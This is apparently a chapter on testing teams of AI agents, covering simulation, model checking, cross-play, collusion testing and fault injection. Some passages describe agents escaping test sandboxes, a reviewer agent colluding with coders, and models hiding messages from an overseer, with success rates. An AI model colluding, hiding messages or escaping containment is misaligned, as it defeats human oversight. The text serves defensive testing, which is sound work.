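In a fictional example, the fleet's testers plant 60 vessels on separate days and recreate each search in the simulator. The fleet finds 48 vessels live (80 per cent) and 54 in simulation (90 per cent), so the simulator overestimates the detection rate by 10 percentage points. In 10,000 further simulated searches, the fleet finds 92 per cent, and subtracting the 10 points gives a corrected estimate of 82 per cent.

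The simulation makes this estimate more precise only if it fails in the same cases as the real fleet. The live trials alone have a margin of error of about 10 points. If all six vessels missed in simulation are among the twelve missed live, the combined margin falls to about 8 points. If none of the six is among the twelve, it rises to about 14, and testers would do better to ignore the simulator. The totals are the same in both cases, so testers can tell them apart only by comparing each live trial with its paired simulation.

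Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with a robot arm that picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 pairs, their method saved 20 to 25 per cent of the live trials when simulated and real results correlated moderately or well (0.59 and 0.72), and none when the correlation was about zero. The experiments involved one arm, not a team. For a team near a threshold like the drone swarm's critical region, the correlation could be poor, because the simulated team may be in a different state from the real one.

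The method also requires testers to draw the paired conditions at random from those they expect in service, because selecting trials adaptively for their difficulty would bias the correction. Testers normally have to fix the number of live trials in advance too, but *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) proposes a version that remains valid no matter when they stop. This would suit expensive fleet exercises, although the paper illustrates it only with synthetic examples.

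Testers cannot combine results without knowing where they came from. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) want developers and testers to contribute to a single "body of evidence" that records how realistic each model was and the conditions of each test. Developers often treat their detailed test data as proprietary, so Seif and colleagues suggest sharing summaries, such as a map of where in a camera's view the software misses objects.

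### Calculating mission success with a probabilistic model

Simulation samples the ways a team's mission could unfold, whereas probabilistic model checking calculates the chance of success from a mathematical model that includes all of them. *Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Robot Systems* (Giampapa, 2013), a presentation from Carnegie Mellon University, made an early case for using model checking on robot teams. Giampapa argued that engineers could measure how well individual robots performed and use the results to predict the team's performance.

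Giampapa modelled each robot as a discrete-time Markov chain. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) defines such a chain as having a finite set of states, a starting state, and a probability for each move from one state to another. Giampapa used PRISM, a program that can calculate from such a chain the probability of eventually reaching a state labelled "success".

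Suppose two robots must clear two cells of ground, each containing one mine. One robot works while the other waits. On each attempt, the working robot clears the cell with probability 0.90, breaks down with probability 0.08, or misses the mine with probability 0.02, which ends the mission in failure. If it breaks down, the other robot takes over the same cell. The numbers are fictional. The model's six states are success, failure and the four in the table.

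| Robots left | Cells left | Calculation | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.90 × 0.900 | 0.810 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.900 | 0.972 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.90 × 0.972 + 0.08 × 0.810 | 0.940 |

The last row represents the start of the mission, so a second robot raises the chance of success from 81 to 94 per cent. This assumes the second robot always learns of the breakdown. If the message gets through only 80 per cent of the time, and the mission fails when it doesn't, the chance of success falls to 91.4 per cent.

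A third robot, with perfect messages, would raise the chance to only 95.5 per cent, and no number of robots could take it above 95.7, because extra robots can replace broken ones but cannot undo a missed mine. Giampapa's larger model of mine clearing gave similar results. Success peaked at five robots and was almost as high with three, and better detection helped more than better defusing.

The number of states multiplies with each added robot, which limits the method. Twelve robots with 20 states each have about 4 × 10¹⁵ combinations. Even a realistic model of one robot can be large. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) describes a model of a single search drone that has 116,191,709 states. The model gave a range for the probability of mission success, 0.6787 to 0.7610, because the researchers had rounded the timings both up and down.

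Giampapa kept his models small by dividing the mission into parts, treating the robots as nearly independent, and combining their results with standard reliability formulas. This can remove the interactions that team testing is meant to find. *QANAD* (2024) describes a hospital that needs a 99.9 per cent chance of delivering a medicine and sends two robots by different routes. If the routes fail independently, each 3 per cent of the time, both fail 0.09 per cent of the time, which meets the requirement. But the paper notes that the doors on both routes might be closed at once. If this happened on one delivery in 100, the plan would no longer meet the requirement. Model checking is therefore most useful for small, well-defined parts of a team's behaviour, such as a handover rule, with probabilities that testers have measured in live trials.

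### From mocked tools to limited live use

Software agents go through a similar sequence. In early tests, mocks (stand-ins that return scripted replies) replace the real tools or even the language model. The agents then work in a sandbox, a closed environment with real tools but no access to live systems. The table shows fictional numbers for the software-maintenance team.

| Step | What it can show | What it hides | Result that permits the next step |
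|---|---|---|---|
| Mocked tools | Whether agents call the right tools and pass work to the right colleague | How real tools and models behave | Every automated test passes |
| Sandbox | Whether the five agents can fix planted bugs together | Unclear bug reports, old code and heavy workloads | The team fixes 85 of 100 planted bugs and makes no attempt to reach outside |
| Copied production data | How the team handles 300 real bug reports from the past | How users and staff react to its changes | The team meets its 80 per cent target on tests the agents have never seen |
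| Limited live use | Whether fixes last in one low-risk service | Rare faults and the effects of a full workload | Staff reopen or undo no more than 20 per cent of fixes within 30 days |

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) shows how developers at BMW and Amazon Web Services automate the earliest tests. These structural tests check what happens inside an agent as well as its final answer. A trace records each step, such as a call to a tool or the language model, and an assertion compares the trace with what should have happened.

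In one test, a customer gives a driver-assistance agent a new phone number. The test passes if the trace shows that the agent looked up the customer and then called the update tool with the correct number. The wording of the reply does not matter, so the same test works in several languages. In another test, a mocked language model follows a script for the first part of a conversation, then the real model takes over and has to book an appointment for winter tyres. This lets developers test a late stage of a conversation without waiting for the agents to reach it by chance.

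For the software-maintenance team, a mock could make the reviewer reject a change, so that the test always exercises the route back to a coder. The trace would show whether the change reached a coder and whether the deployer acted on it.

Kohl and colleagues arrange their tests in a pyramid, with many quick tests of components at the bottom, tests of interactions in the middle and a few tests of the complete system at the top. Every change to the instructions, model or data restarts the sequence, and a failure at any level stops the release. They warn that mocking every component reveals little about how they work together. Their evidence is qualitative. Their developers found the causes of failures faster, but the researchers say measuring the benefit would require a large study comparing projects with and without structural tests.

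Agents broke out of supposedly isolated tests in 2026, so testers have to check a sandbox's isolation before relying on it. They remove passwords and personal details from copied production data. They also prefer bug reports newer than the model's training data, because the model may have already seen the published fixes for older bugs. When live use begins, the agents only propose changes at first, and staff decide whether to apply them. The deployer then gets permission to act alone in one service at a time, and staff keep the previous version ready to restore within minutes.

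## Testing how agents work with one another

In every environment so far, from the simulator to limited live use, the team's developers chose its members. But teams rarely keep the same members for long. The coastguard may replace a worn-out satellite with one from another supplier, and the owner of the software-maintenance team may switch one coder to a different company's model. Testers therefore need to find out how an agent performs with unfamiliar partners.

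### Why an agent has no single score

Suppose the coastguard buys satellites from two suppliers, A and B. When two satellites find the same vessel at the same moment, one of them should follow it. Supplier A's software assigns the vessel to the satellite with the lower number, and supplier B's assigns it to the one with the higher number. The table gives fictional figures for how many vessels out of 100 each pair follows.

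| | Partner from A | Partner from B |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite from A | 96 | 48 |
| Satellite from B | 48 | 94 |

In a mixed pair, if A's satellite has the lower number, both satellites follow the vessel. If it has the higher number, each leaves the vessel to the other, and the vessel escapes. The fleet's rule about confirmed handovers doesn't help, because neither satellite has taken the vessel yet. Supplier A could truthfully advertise a score of 96, but a coastguard that already owned B's satellites would get 48.

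Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, explain why this problem is worse for partners than for opponents. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result whatever the opponent does, so a developer can perfect a player without knowing which opponent it will face. Players with a shared goal have no such guarantee, because several solutions may work equally well but be incompatible, as with driving on the left and driving on the right.

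The report divides failures between agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, like the satellites from A and B. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though they could all gain from it. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete or check each other. The report also lists seven risk factors, such as private information and feedback loops, that can contribute to any of these failures.

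### Cross-play

The basic test for miscoordination is cross-play, in which testers pair agents that developers trained or built separately. Self-play pairs an agent with a copy of itself. Because the two partners may have different roles, testers run each pair both ways round and average the results:

J(i, j) = ½ × [J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) + J(πⱼ¹, πᵢ²)]

Here πᵢ¹ is the way agent *i* plays role 1, πⱼ² is the way agent *j* plays role 2, and each J in the brackets is the expected score of that pairing. If an agent scores much higher in self-play than in cross-play, its success depends on habits that other agents do not share.

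Researchers developed this test with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. Programs that trained with copies of themselves could learn private codes that were useless with anyone else, such as a colour hint that meant "play your newest card". In 2020 Hu and colleagues introduced the name "zero-shot coordination" for the task of working with a stranger without practice or prior agreement. They proposed a training rule called other-play, which stops a program from relying on arbitrary choices such as which colour has which meaning.

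Language-model agents now face the same task. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests them on small games that each isolate one difficulty. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without penalty, or she can remove the wall for a 5-point penalty. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Either player can also end the game for a reward of one point or less.

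The light could mean "cat" or "dog", and either code earns 10 points if both players use it. If *p* is the chance that Bob reads the light as Alice intends, signalling earns an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) points. Removing the wall earns 5 points with any partner who names the animal in front of him, so signalling is better only if *p* is above 0.75. With a stranger, *p* is about a half, so Alice should remove the wall.

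Hayler and colleagues asked five models to write programs that played both roles, and told them to aim for high scores in cross-play. The table gives the average points.

| Model | Program with itself | Two programs by the same model | With other models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
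| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

The values in the middle column are rough because they come from only three pairs per model. They still show that using one model for the whole team does not ensure compatibility, since two programs by the same model could use opposite codes. Many programs put the animals and the signals in order and then paired them, but not all of them used the same order. Some treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so that "off" meant cat, while others listed "on" first. Alphabetical order would also change with the language of the instructions, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

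A shared ordering can also help agents coordinate. In a small card game with a similar choice between two equally good codes, programs written by different models averaged 9.53 points out of 10 because nearly all of them matched the labels the same way. Older methods that ignore the meaning of words would have taken the safe option, which was worth 8 points.

More capable models were not reliably better partners. When models played turn by turn instead of writing programs, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time as Alice, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so at most 11 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 0 to 74 per cent as the researchers let it reason more. The much smaller Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the wall. Testers should therefore repeat the cross-play tests if the maintenance team's owner upgrades one agent's model, even if the new model does better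 on coding benchmarks.

Average scores can hide the difference between a reliable team and an erratic one. A pair that always earns 8 points has the same average as a pair that earns 10 in four games out of five and nothing in the fifth. Hayler and colleagues therefore also report how often a pair fails outright. In the cat-and-dog game, pairs of programs written by different models failed outright 51 per cent of the time.

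Agents can find it harder to work with copies of themselves than with other agents. The paper describes a video of two Waymo driverless cars at a narrow passage, each hesitating to let the other through. This caution works well with human drivers, who usually go ahead, but two copies can wait for each other. In another of the games, two players had ten rounds to pick matching levers. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 2.3 points out of 10 with themselves and 6.2 with other models' programs. Copies may do badly in such games because they change their choices at the same moment, as satellites 7 and 8 did when they kept turning towards the tanker and away again.

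### Held-out partners

Cross-play among a few known agents still lets developers tune their agent to those partners. Testers can prevent this by withholding some partners, as they do with test data. Melting Pot, a collection of test games that DeepMind researchers released in 2021 and extended in 2022, made this a standard procedure. Developers train their agents in a game, and evaluators then place them in a group with background agents that the developers have not seen. The score is the average reward of the developers' agents. These agents are the majority in some tests and newcomers to an established group in others.

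For the fleet, held-out partners could include another supplier's satellites, earlier versions of the fleet's own software and simple programs that follow fixed rules. They should also include agents from places with different conventions. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two models together failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The experiment used GPT-3.5, an old model, but a newer one would face the same problem if it couldn't learn the other driver's rule in time. A repeat of the experiment should add two models trained on the same country's rules, to confirm that the mismatch caused the failures and not the training itself.

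The number of partners matters more than the number of runs, because repeated successes with the same partner are not independent evidence. New satellite software would have to succeed with all of 59 randomly chosen partners for testers to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it works with at least 95 per cent of such partners. Few projects can find that many, so a report should name the partners tested and give the worst result as well as the average.

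An agent may fail with a new partner for a simple reason. When a handover between language-model agents fails, Capsalis suggests checking whether the receiving agent has a misleading name or a poorly written role description. Testers should correct such faults and test the pair again before concluding that the two agents' strategies are incompatible.

### Team size, make-up and habits

Results for pairs can predict part of what happens in a larger team. Twelve satellites form 66 pairs. If one satellite comes from supplier B, 11 of the pairs are mixed, and if six do, 36 are mixed. The table applies the pair scores from the first example, assuming every pair meets equally often.

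| Satellites from A | Satellites from B | Mixed pairs | Vessels followed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 88 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 69 |
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 94 |

Replacing a single satellite causes the fleet to lose eight vessels in every 100, even though the new satellite passes every test with others of its kind. The calculation covers only meetings between two satellites. If three find the same vessel, or many compete for one ground station, the result may be better or worse than predicted, so testers also need to run teams of several sizes and compare the results with the prediction.

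Agents that work together for longer may develop shared habits. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a ten-round version of the signalling game, in which players would score 50 by always taking the safe option and 100 with a perfect code. Playing turn by turn with copies of themselves, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 and GPT-5.2 averaged 83, so their players usually established a code during the game. Programs written by different models averaged 25, half the score for always taking the safe option.

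The researchers also gave all the agents the same short instruction to avoid any convention that an equally good one could replace. In the single-round game, this raised the average for programs by different models from −0.51 to 4.46. In the ten-round game, it reduced both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 to 50, because they took the safe option in every round and never built a code. An owner who adopts such a rule needs to test it on both short and long jobs.

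Agents in service may work together for months, much longer than a ten-round test. To study longer runs, testers can save each agent's memory at intervals and then swap partners. In a fictional trial, a coder and reviewer with three months of shared memory fix 84 per cent of bugs, while the same pair with empty memories fixes 79 per cent. If the coder keeps its memory but gets a reviewer with none, the rate falls to 71 per cent. Shared memory therefore adds five percentage points while the pair stays together, but replacing the reviewer leaves the team eight points below a pair with empty memories. The owner could clear both memories whenever one agent changes, but this would also erase what the agents have learned about the software.

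### Agents with mixed motives

Some agents have to work alongside agents that serve a different owner. Suppose the coastguard's fleet shares a ground station with a weather company's satellites. Each operator can take its agreed share of time or book extra. The table gives fictional figures for the reports delivered per hour, with the coastguard's first.

| | Weather company takes its share | Weather company books extra |
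|---|---|---|
| Coastguard takes its share | 8 and 8 | 3 and 10 |
| Coastguard books extra | 10 and 3 | 5 and 5 |

Booking extra gives the coastguard more reports whatever the weather company does. But if both book extra, each delivers five reports when it could have delivered eight. Hammond and colleagues would call this conflict. They use the term when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could be better for some of them without being worse for the others.

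A test that scores only the coastguard's reports would always favour software that books extra. Testers should also report the combined total, which is 16 when both share and 10 when both book extra. They also need different partners, including one that always shares, one that always books extra and one that copies the other operator's last choice. In long runs, testers can use the copying partner to check whether the coastguard's software can return to sharing after a dispute.

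### Rankings that go in circles

When agents compete, version A may beat B and B may beat C, while C beats A. Such results are called non-transitive, and no single ranking can represent them. Suppose three versions of the booking software compete for time slots at the ground station. The table gives the percentage of slots that the version in each row wins. The numbers are fictional.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
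|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80 | 35 | 57.5 |
| B | 20 | – | 75 | 47.5 |
| C | 65 | 25 | – | 45.0 |

A has the highest average, although it usually loses to C. The order also depends on the entrants. If testers add an exact copy of C, which splits its slots evenly with the original, the averages become 50.0 for A, 56.7 for B and 46.7 for C. B now comes first, although none of the software has changed and A still wins 80 per cent of slots against B.

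Testers should therefore publish the whole table and base any ranking on a stated use. If the coastguard expects 10 per cent of its rivals to use A, 30 per cent B and 60 per cent C, B is the best choice. It would win 62 per cent of slots, compared with 50 for A and 44 for C, counting a contest between copies as even. If the coastguard knows nothing about its rivals and wants to limit its losses, it should choose A, whose worst result is 35 per cent, compared with 20 for B and 25 for C.

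Testers can use game theory to summarise the results in a way that extra copies of a version do not distort. They look for a mixture of versions that no single version can beat on average. Here the mixture is about 36 per cent A, 21 per cent B and 43 per cent C, and each version wins exactly half its slots against it. Adding a copy of C would only split C's 43 per cent between the two copies. By this measure the three versions are equally good, which is a fairer description of versions that beat one another in a circle than ranking any of them first.

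Average scores in cooperative tests have the same weakness. If most of the partners in a cross-play test come from supplier A, satellites from A will get the highest average because they work with satellites from their own supplier more often than the others do.

### Comparing a team with a single agent

An owner also needs to know whether a team is better than one agent with the same resources. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single language-model agent with four team designs. In the independent design, agents work separately and a program joins their answers without checking them. In the centralised design, a lead agent divides the work and checks the results. In the decentralised design, agents discuss the task with one another. The hybrid design combines a lead agent with some direct discussion between agents.

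The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, design and task, using the same tools and instructions throughout. The table gives each team's change relative to the single agent, averaged over eight or nine models.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
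| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Work at a command line | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Across all tasks and designs, the average change was −0.3 per cent. Teams helped most when the work divided into parts that agents could do at the same time. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while others studied the news and the effects on operations. Teams did worst when each step depended on the previous one. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and finished in three steps. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory. It spent much of its effort on messages.

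Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. On office tasks, however, the single agent completed 62.9 per cent and the decentralised team still did slightly better. Their statistical model correctly identified the best design for 87 per cent of combinations that were not used to build it, but it explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, so it is more useful for choosing between designs than for predicting how well one will perform.

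The software repair results are the most relevant to the maintenance team, and in those no team design beat the single agent. But the researchers used only 20 repair tasks for each combination, so the difference of about one percentage point between the hybrid team and the single agent could easily be chance. They also did not test a team with the maintenance team's exact roles.

"Equal compute" in this study means that teams and single agents had the same maximum number of reasoning steps in total. The teams still used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Some of the teams' gains may therefore come from the extra text, while their losses occurred despite it. The paper cites earlier work in which debate between agents did not reliably beat a single agent that answered several times and kept its most common answer.

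The maintenance team's testers could make a stricter comparison by giving one agent the team's whole token budget. Suppose the team fixes 82 per cent of bugs using 400,000 tokens per bug, and a single agent fixes 70 per cent using 100,000. If the single agent fixes 80 per cent when it makes four attempts and submits the one that passes the most automated tests, most of the team's 12-point advantage would have come from its larger budget.

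Studies of team size also find that more agents are not always better. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares four arrangements, from one agent to seven, on command-line tasks. Larger arrangements improved accuracy only if the underlying model was capable enough, and performance peaked at an intermediate size while cost kept rising roughly in proportion to size. Of the tasks each arrangement solved at least once, it solved fewer than half consistently across runs. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on college physics questions, the best team size was two agents for Qwen2.5-72B and four for Llama-3.1-70B. Neither result comes from a comparison at equal compute, but together they suggest that testers should find the best team size again whenever the model changes. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*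 that closer links between agents also let errors spread. The most accurate design therefore still has to pass fault tests.

### Testing for unwanted coordination

Some agents should not cooperate. The maintenance team's reviewer, for example, is there to catch the coders' mistakes and is useless if it learns to approve whatever they send. Hammond and colleagues note that collusion can arise without any developer intending it. Research they cite found that margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competing petrol stations after German stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017. The researchers inferred collusion from the prices because they had no messages between the algorithms to read.

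Testers look first for a result that harms someone outside the group and that independent agents would be unlikely to produce. This alone is weak evidence of an agreement between the agents. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. No customer would pay that price, and neither seller gained. Agents that run on the same model may also make the same choices without any agreement, because they share blind spots.

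Testers can get stronger evidence by changing one part of the relationship at a time. In a hypothetical test, the reviewer receives the same 200 flawed changes twice, once under the usual coder's name and once under an unfamiliar name. It approves 30 under the usual name and 10 under the other. A shared blind spot cannot explain the difference because the code is identical, but the reviewer may have learned to trust a coder with a good record. Testers can then reword the coder's comments without changing their meaning. If approvals fall, the original wording may have carried a hidden signal. A signal may be present even if approvals do not fall, because Hammond and colleagues point out that watermarks, which are related patterns hidden in text, can survive rewording.

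Agents may pass hidden messages to one another. The report describes a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one model tried to pass a secret to another in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded without detection in 26 per cent of attempts and GPT-3.5 in 18 per cent. The rate rose when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Agents that have worked together for months would have such knowledge, so the overseer should have access to their shared memory.

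These figures come from one task with older models, and they do not measure how often a test would miss collusion in a working team. Hammond and colleagues call collusion between language-model agents "highly under-explored", and testers have no established error rates to rely on. Researchers have since begun to study audits for collusion inside teams that are meant to cooperate, as in *Colosseum* (2026).

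Testers can estimate the error rates of their method for detecting collusion by planting cases. They instruct some pairs of agents to collude, leave others alone, and give the logs to an evaluator who does not know which pairs were instructed. If the evaluator catches all 59 planted cases, the method misses fewer than 5 per cent of cases like those, at 95 per cent confidence. Collusion that agents learn by themselves may be harder to spot than collusion on instruction, so the method could miss more of it.

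False alarms matter too, because collusion is probably rare. Suppose one run in 100 involves collusion, and a method catches 90 per cent of colluding runs but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. In 10,000 runs, it will flag 90 of the 100 colluding runs and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so about 15 per cent of its alarms will be correct. After an alarm, testers should repeat the test with different names, partners and wording, and report collusion only if the new results support it.

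## Testing with faults, failures and compromised agents

Testers who plant cases of collusion know the right answers in advance, so they can count how many cases their method finds. In fault injection, testers likewise cause a fault deliberately, such as a lost message or a dead satellite, and measure how much it harms the team. Waiting for faults to happen naturally takes too long. The fleet's first double loss of contact came in its second month of service, when a busy strait already depended on it.

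### How to inject a fault

The steps below use the fleet as an example, with fictional numbers.

1. Choose the fault and its severity. The testers delay messages by 30 seconds, which is longer than a satellite takes to turn.
2. Choose the agent or link. They pick the link between satellites 7 and 8.
3. Choose the moment and the duration. The delay starts when one satellite offers the other a vessel, and it lasts ten minutes. During a quiet search, the same delay might do no harm.
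4. Fix the tolerated loss before the first run. The owner accepts losing at most 2 per cent of the vessels that the fleet would otherwise have kept in view, and wants normal service back within five minutes of the delay ending.
5. Run matched trials. The testers simulate each day twice with the same ships and weather, once with the fault and once without.
6. Confirm that the fault took effect, then measure its spread and the recovery time. The testers count the satellites whose records became wrong as well as the vessels lost.

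Suppose the testers run 500 pairs, each with one vessel to hand over. Without the fault, the fleet keeps 480 of the vessels in view. With the fault, it loses 24 of those 480, or 5 per cent, so it fails the test.

Because language-model agents vary from run to run, some of their failures in a faulted run would have happened anyway. Testers can estimate how many by repeating the run without the fault. Suppose the software-maintenance team fixes 100 bugs in a normal run. If it fails on six of them in a second normal run and on 20 in a run with the fault, the fault accounts for only about 14 of the 20 failures. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults into language-model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. It records matching traces of the normal and faulted runs, which users have to compare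 themselves.

The table gives one test of each main type for both teams. The tolerated results for the fleet are fictional.

| Fault | Satellite fleet | Software-maintenance team | Tolerated result for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost message | A handover confirmation never arrives | A rejected change never gets back to the coder | Two satellites may follow one vessel for up to 10 minutes, but none releases it |
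| Late message | A neighbour's plan arrives after the satellite has turned | The reviewer's comments arrive after the coder has moved on | No satellite releases a vessel early |
| Altered message | A vessel's position arrives with one digit changed | A bug report arrives without its last paragraph | The receiver rejects the message and asks for it again |
| Contradictory messages | Satellite 4 tells the controller that it is following a vessel and tells satellite 5 that it is not | The planner gives both coders the same task | The controller alerts the ground crew within 2 minutes |
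| Dead member | A satellite stops transmitting | One coder's model goes offline | The fleet still observes every strait at least every 20 minutes |
| Degraded sensor | A camera gradually loses contrast | A test tool returns old results | Another satellite checks the doubtful sightings |
| Hostile member | A satellite claims vessels and does not follow them | A coder adds defects on purpose | The fleet loses at most 5 more vessels in 100 than it would if that satellite were dead |

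A degraded sensor can do more harm than a failed one, because the rest of the team keeps using its data. In a fleet that uses cameras to detect vessels, testers can reduce a camera's contrast in small steps to find the point where the fleet starts missing vessels, and check whether anyone receives a warning before that point.

A hostile satellite does the same harm as a dead one and also misleads its neighbours. If the fleet loses 3 of every 100 vessels when a satellite is dead and 11 when it is hostile, the 8 extra losses come from the fleet trusting false messages.

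Engineers call a member that sends false or contradictory messages Byzantine. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in 1982 that, if messages carry no signatures, members can be sure of reaching agreement only when fewer than a third of them are Byzantine. A team of twelve satellites can therefore tolerate three Byzantine members. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that, across several network layouts, teams of language-model agents coped better with Byzantine members than teams of traditional agents did. Members can still agree on a wrong answer, since honest members can all make the same mistake.

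When an agent acts on false information, testers also need to know what else it had seen by then. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied single agents with tools in 1,191 runs with injected faults. In one kind of fault, a booking tool reported that it had changed a flight when it had not. An agent that told the customer about the new flight might have ignored the unchanged booking, or might not have looked at it yet. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point, but in 27 of these the evidence appeared only after the agent had first used the information. Testers who counted all 44 as ignored evidence would be wrong about most of them, and might change how the agent weighs evidence when it needed to check sooner.

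### Communication faults in teams of language-model agents

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the messages between agents on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. They used three models and three team structures, and ran every combination three times. The first structure is a chain in which a planner instructs a worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence, and a final agent decides. The second adds a direct route from the worker to the final agent. In the third, a supervisor gives the task to one worker and judges the evidence that comes back.

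In the main experiment, the researchers scheduled 16,200 faulted runs. The fault never took effect in 318 of them, usually a sign that the run had ended early, so the analysis covers 15,882. Of these, 80.2 per cent failed. The success rate was 3.3 per cent for the chain, 3.2 per cent for the supervisor and 53.0 per cent for the structure with the extra route.

The extra route helped only if it already carried the evidence when the fault struck. It raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points when the worker's evidence was lost on its way to the verifier, but by less than one point when the fault hit an earlier message, before the routes split. On a matched set of runs, changing the structure by adding this route rescued between 19.3 and 27.0 per cent of failures, while changing the model rescued only 0.2 to 4.5 per cent.

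Some failures were silent, meaning the team carried on with no immediate sign of trouble and failed later. The table covers the 8,335 failures with complete records.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message replayed | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost, or deadline missed | 0% |

A lost message leaves an obvious gap, but an agent can read an incomplete message and continue without noticing that anything is missing. A test plan that only cuts communication links would therefore miss most silent failures.

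Users might see better results than these success rates suggest, because Zhou and colleagues could require the right evidence as well as the right answer. In one run, the team gave the expected answer but failed because three pieces of evidence were missing. Many failures were also easy to prevent. In a smaller trial, resending lost messages and removing duplicates raised success from 0 to 100 per cent for those two faults. When part of the evidence was missing, checking it and fetching it again raised success from 55.6 to 100 per cent. Neither method helped when the fault affected every route the evidence could take.

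Teams sometimes recovered because their work gave them another chance to read the data. In website administration, for example, agents read tables from the site repeatedly. A table was lost in 110 runs with one model. Agents received another table later in 82 of those runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed.

A team can also succeed even when a fault has spread between its agents. In one trial of the structure with the extra route, every faulted run succeeded, but in 97.2 per cent of those runs an intermediate agent had accepted bad evidence. Without the extra route, those errors could have reached the final decision.

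The most harmful fault depended on the task. With the extra route in place, altered content caused failure in 99.6 per cent of shopping runs but 3.1 per cent of software repair runs. Missing evidence caused failure in 53.0 per cent of shopping runs and all software repair runs. The maintenance team's testers should therefore test incomplete messages early, although they may get different figures under their own rule for what counts as a fix.

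### How team structure changes the damage

Researchers disagree about whether a hierarchy protects a team. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchies, 10.5 per cent in groups of peers and 23.7 per cent in chains. But in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the team with a supervisor did no better than the chain.

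The two hierarchies differ in what the top agent receives. Huang and colleagues attribute their result to a senior agent that sees several versions of the answer from agents doing the same job. Zhou and colleagues' supervisor sees only one worker's output, so it has nothing to compare it with. The kinds of fault also differ between the studies, but both results fit the view that a team is safer when the deciding agent has more than one source. The maintenance team's two coders work on different tasks, so the reviewer sees only one version of each change.

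An error does the most damage when it starts with an agent that the whole team relies on. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions and ran six common frameworks for building agent teams. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer. In two frameworks built around a coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached the whole team, while one that began with a worker reached 9.7 per cent of agents in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. Ordinary mistakes may spread less, because language-model agents tend to give their instructions more weight than messages from other agents.

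Xie and colleagues also derived a condition for an error to grow at first:

βρ > δ

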